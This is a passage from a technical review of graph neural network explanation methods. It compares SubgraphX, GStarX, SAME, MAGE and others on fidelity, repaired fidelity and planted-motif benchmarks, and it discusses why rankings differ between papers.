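Both methods estimate scores with the same formula, so SAME's gains come mainly from its different search and its freedom to combine separate pieces. On MUTAG, the two methods that can return disconnected atoms had nearly twice SubgraphX's fidelity. On 30 Graph-SST5 sentences, with nine pieces available to combine, SAME's fidelity was also higher when each piece was a single word (0.403) than when pieces could have up to five words (0.360), though using single words took almost three times as long. Requiring connected explanations can therefore reduce fidelity, but disconnected explanations don't always do better, since GStarX did much worse than SubgraphX on BBBP.

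To combine the two measures, Ye and colleagues also report harmonic fidelity, which GStarX's original tests introduced. It multiplies fidelity by sparsity to get $m_1$ and inverse fidelity by one minus sparsity to get $m_2$, and then takes a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{(1 + m_1)(1 - m_2)}{2 + m_1 - m_2}$$

An explanation that scores zero on both measures gets a combined score of 0.5, and most published results lie between 0.49 and 0.62. SAME scored highest on the five graph classification datasets, by 1.9% on average, while SubgraphX scored highest on BA-Shapes.

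The combined measure doesn't solve the problem with node 3. For {3}, $m_1$ is 0.72 and $m_2$ is 0.18, so $H$ is 0.56. For {1, 2, 3}, $m_1$ is 0.36 and $m_2$ is 0.18, so $H$ is 0.51. The single node ranks higher because it is smaller, although the network outputs nothing for it alone. Among candidates of equal size, the complete trio {1, 2, 3} does score higher than {2, 3, 4}, which gets 0.34.

### Why the rankings differ between papers

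The original GStarX tests used each method's best harmonic fidelity across eight sparsity levels to compare explanations of different sizes. GStarX did best on four of six datasets, including MUTAG, where it scored 0.617 to SubgraphX's 0.525. SubgraphX did best on the other two, BBBP and BA-2Motifs.

Bui and colleagues tested MAGE against all three methods on sentences, with explanations limited to 30% of the words. On Graph-SST2, MAGE had a fidelity of 0.337, ahead of GStarX at 0.273, SubgraphX at 0.225 and SAME at 0.216. The last three were in the opposite order in Ye and colleagues' main results. The next table adds Ye and colleagues' results for other types of network. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights messages by how many neighbours the nodes have, a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights, and a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) sums the messages.

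| Fidelity on Graph-SST2 | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME's tests, GCN | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 |
| SAME's tests, GIN | 0.222 | 0.274 | 0.400 |
| SAME's tests, GAT | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.142 |
| MAGE's tests, GCN | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.216 |

Changing the type of network can reverse the ranking of SubgraphX and GStarX, even within one paper. It can't explain why SAME ranks first in one test and last in another, because both tests used GCNs. Those tests used different trained networks and sparsity levels, and perhaps also different settings for each explainer. Ye and colleagues tuned SAME's settings for each dataset but took the other methods' settings from earlier papers.

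The removal rule can also change the results. Yuan and colleagues measure fidelity by zero-filling, while GStarX deletes absent nodes when it calculates scores. In the five-node example, node 4 alone has a fidelity of 0 under zero-filling and 0.3 under deletion. An explainer that uses one rule can therefore do worse in a test that uses the other.

Running times are also inconsistent between papers. In GStarX's original tests on 50 BBBP molecules, it took 31 seconds per molecule and SubgraphX took 76, close to the time Yuan and colleagues reported. In SAME's tests on BBBP, GStarX took 85 seconds and SubgraphX took 27. The number of network runs is easier to compare across computers. On Graph-SST2, Bui and colleagues count about 2,000 runs for MAGE, 17,000 for GStarX, 24,000 for SAME and 255,000 for SubgraphX.

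SubgraphX runs the network about as many times as there are coalitions of 18 words (262,144). For sentences of up to about 18 words, running the network on every coalition might therefore take no more computation than the search, and it would give the exact merged-player score of every candidate.

Each new method does best overall in the paper that introduces it, so results from developers of rival methods are more convincing. In Ye and colleagues' main table, SubgraphX has higher fidelity than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on all six datasets. It also beats both at finding known motifs on seven of the eight datasets that Bui and colleagues used. SubgraphX's advantage over these two older methods is therefore fairly well supported, but the ranking among SubgraphX, GStarX and SAME is not.

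### Repairing fidelity

Fidelity can also be high because removing nodes produces a graph the network can't handle. An extreme case is the network described earlier, which outputs 0.9 for the full path and 0 if any node is blank. Every possible explanation of its prediction has a fidelity of 0.9, so fidelity doesn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

Bui and colleagues therefore also use a repaired measure from Zheng and colleagues. It removes random parts of the explanation and averages the drops, so the altered graphs stay closer to the original. In the five-node network, suppose each node in the explanation has a 50% chance of being removed. The average drop is 0.45 for {3} and 0.675 for {1, 2, 3}, because losing any one of the three nodes removes the 0.6 effect. It is 0.6 for {2, 3, 4} and 0.525 for {3, 4, 5}. Partial removal therefore distinguishes these four explanations,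 which all have an ordinary fidelity of 0.9. The result still depends on size, since {2, 3} has the same average drop as {2, 3, 4}.

| Method | Graph-SST2: fidelity | Repaired | Twitter: fidelity | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.169 | 0.363 | 0.268 |
| SubgraphX | 0.225 | 0.141 | 0.320 | 0.238 |
| GStarX | 0.273 | 0.161 | 0.425 | 0.276 |
| SAME | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.397 | 0.293 |
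| MAGE | 0.337 | 0.200 | 0.471 | 0.317 |

MAGE ranks first on both measures, but the second-place method depends on the measure. In ordinary fidelity, GStarX is second on both Graph-SST2 and Twitter, a set of posts labelled by sentiment. On the other measure, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network and no cooperative game, is second on Graph-SST2, and SAME is second on Twitter. Some of GStarX's advantage in ordinary fidelity may therefore reflect the network's response to heavily altered sentences.

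The repair reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a sentence with a few missing words can still be unlike the training data.

### Finding planted motifs

If researchers know which part of a graph determines its label, they can check whether an explainer finds that part, without removing anything during the evaluation. Bui and colleagues ran such tests on eight datasets. For graphs with one motif, they used the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the selected nodes and the motif and equals 1 for a perfect match. For graphs that may contain several motifs, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which also measures how well the explainer separates the motifs. An AMI of 0 is no better than chance, and an AMI of 1 is a perfect match.

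| Dataset and measure | Grad-CAM | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, F1 | 0.634 | 0.620 | 0.180 | 0.630 | 0.858 |
| BA-HouseGrid, F1 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.267 | 0.474 | 0.832 |
| SPMotif, F1 | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.203 | 0.410 | 0.547 |
| MNIST75SP, F1 | 0.193 | 0.170 | 0.280 | 0.272 | 0.634 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid, AMI | 0.825 | 0.494 | 0.203 | 0.497 | 0.998 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid, AMI | 0.931 | 0.526 | 0.130 | 0.606 | 0.998 |
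| Mutagenic, AMI | −0.001 | 0.595 | −0.018 | 0.480 | 1.000 |
| Benzene, AMI | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.122 | 0.617 | 0.917 |

Of the eight datasets, MNIST75SP represents images of handwritten digits as graphs of small image regions, Mutagenic and Benzene contain molecules, and the other five are synthetic. MAGE does best on every dataset, and on Mutagenic it recovers the nitro and amino groups perfectly. Although SAME can return explanations with several pieces, SubgraphX does better than SAME on both molecular datasets. Grad-CAM beats both SubgraphX and SAME on four of the eight datasets.

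For all these methods, Bui and colleagues set the number of nodes and the number of separate pieces in the explanation to match the known motifs, so the test doesn't show whether an explainer can find where a motif ends. In practice, a user would have to choose those numbers without knowing the motifs.

A more basic limitation is that the network may use something other than the planted motif that determines the label. BA-2Motifs graphs have 25 nodes and an average of 25.48 edges, which suggests that the random part of each graph is a tree. If so, a graph with a ring has 25 edges, a graph with a house has 26, and the only triangle in any graph is the roof of a house. A network could classify the graphs by detecting that triangle. The correct explanation of a "house" prediction would then be the triangle's three nodes, which would get an F1 score of only 0.75 against the five-node house.

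A network with two classes also only needs to recognise one of the motifs. If it outputs "ring" whenever it finds no house, no part of a ring graph is responsible for the prediction in the way the house is for the other class, and removing the ring would leave the prediction unchanged. This could help explain why six of the seven methods that Ye and colleagues tested on BA-2Motifs have fidelities between 0.43 and 0.55. We would expect an average near 0.5 if removing the motif had a large effect in one class and almost none in the other.

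For molecules, researchers don't agree on the ground truth. Yuan and colleagues count SubgraphX's selection of carbon rings in MUTAG as a success. Ye and colleagues treat only the nitro groups as correct, and Bui and colleagues accept nitro and amino groups in their larger set of mutagenic molecules. Carbon rings occur in both classes of MUTAG, so a ring alone doesn't distinguish them. In one molecule from GStarX's original tests, the oxygens of the nitro groups alone had an inverse fidelity of −0.234, and the complete groups had −0.143. An explainer that correctly selected the oxygens a network relies on would score lower for omitting the nitrogens.

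A success in these tests is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. MAGE has no access to chemical labels when it explains a prediction, so its perfect match on Mutagenic is good evidence both that the network uses the labelled groups and that MAGE can find them. GStarX's score of about zero on the same dataset could mean that the explainer failed or that the network relies on only part of each group. MAGE's result makes the second possibility less likely, but a low score from a single explainer couldn't distinguish between the two.

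### Newer explainers and human readers

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested GraphEXT with GCNs and GINs on six datasets. With GINs, it had higher fidelity and lower inverse fidelity than the other methods on most datasets. *FSX*, from 2026, reports that its method had higher fidelity than GraphEXT and three other methods on two molecular and two sentence datasets, had lower inverse fidelity on most of them, and took less time.

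Neither paper includes SubgraphX, SAME or MAGE in its comparison, so neither shows whether another method now outperforms merged-player scores. *FSX* limits the game to a small part of the graph and weights both the value function and the marginal contributions by the importance of the network's internal messages. Because it makes these changes together, its results don't show how much of the gain comes from the cooperative game.

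Papillon and Miolane do include SubgraphX in their tests, and they found that high-scoring single atoms overlapped known motifs more than its subgraphs did. TopoSHAP's greedy search, which uses no Shapley values and drops the part that matters least at each step, also produces compact explanations that match or outperform those of existing graph explainers.

On the five-node example, this greedy search would remove node 4 with no loss and then node 5 with a loss of 0.3, leaving {1, 2, 3}. For $n$ players it needs at most $(n^2+n)/2$ runs, or 465 with 30 atoms as players. SubgraphX uses more runs than that to score three candidates. The greedy search can fail when two parts matter only together or can replace each other, but it is a strong, simple alternative that tests of Shapley-based methods should include.

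The claim that connected subgraphs are easier for people to understand needs a different kind of evidence. Yuan and colleagues support it with example pictures, and warn that human evaluations may be inaccurate when nobody knows the correct explanation. For example, a picture of a nitro group can look right to a chemist whether or not the network uses it. A more direct test would be to show people either a connected subgraph or the same number of scattered nodes, and ask them to predict the network's output after a specified change. This would measure what they have learned about the network without requiring a known correct explanation.

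### Separating the score from the search

Most published comparisons change the score, the search and the permitted shape of the explanation together. Three partly separate these changes. In one, Yuan and colleagues kept SubgraphX's search but replaced the Shapley value with the raw output, which lowered fidelity. In another, SAME kept the score but changed the search and the permitted shapes, which raised fidelity on MUTAG from 0.379 to 0.702. A better Shapley estimate therefore can't fully explain why one explainer beats another.

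In the third comparison, Bui and colleagues ran MAGE's search with two scores: the Shapley-Taylor index, in which any nodes can cooperate, and the Myerson-Taylor index, in which only connected nodes can.

| F1 score | BA-2Motifs | BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, connection not required | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor, connected subgraphs only | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor, connection not required | 0.854 | 0.819 |
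| Myerson-Taylor, connected subgraphs only | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Changing the score raised F1 by 0.15 to 0.20, while requiring a connected explanation raised it by at most 0.013. This is the clearest evidence here that the choice of score matters, and it supports letting only connected nodes cooperate. But both scores average marginal contributions with Shapley-type weights, so the test shows the effect of changing the game, not whether the Shapley formula is better than a simpler rule for the same game.

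A simpler rule for comparison would average only two cases, in which the candidate joins first or last. Once the outputs for the full and blank graphs are known, this takes two runs per candidate instead of SubgraphX's 200. In the five-node example, it scores {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} at 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, ranking them in the same order as the merged-player score. If it did equally well on real molecules, the rest of the Shapley calculation would add little to the choice of subgraph.

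The extra coalitions matter in some cases. The simpler rule gives {2, 3} and {3, 4} the same score, 0.45, because removing either one destroys the whole output and neither produces any output alone. The merged-player score gives them 0.45 and 0.35 because, in coalitions that contain node 1 but neither node 2 nor node 4, adding {2, 3} completes the trio and adding {3, 4} does not. To find out how often this changes the explanation, researchers could calculate both scores exactly for every connected candidate in small molecules, then compare the fidelity and inverse fidelity of the highest-scoring candidates at the same size. Scoring every candidate exactly would remove the effects of sampling and search.
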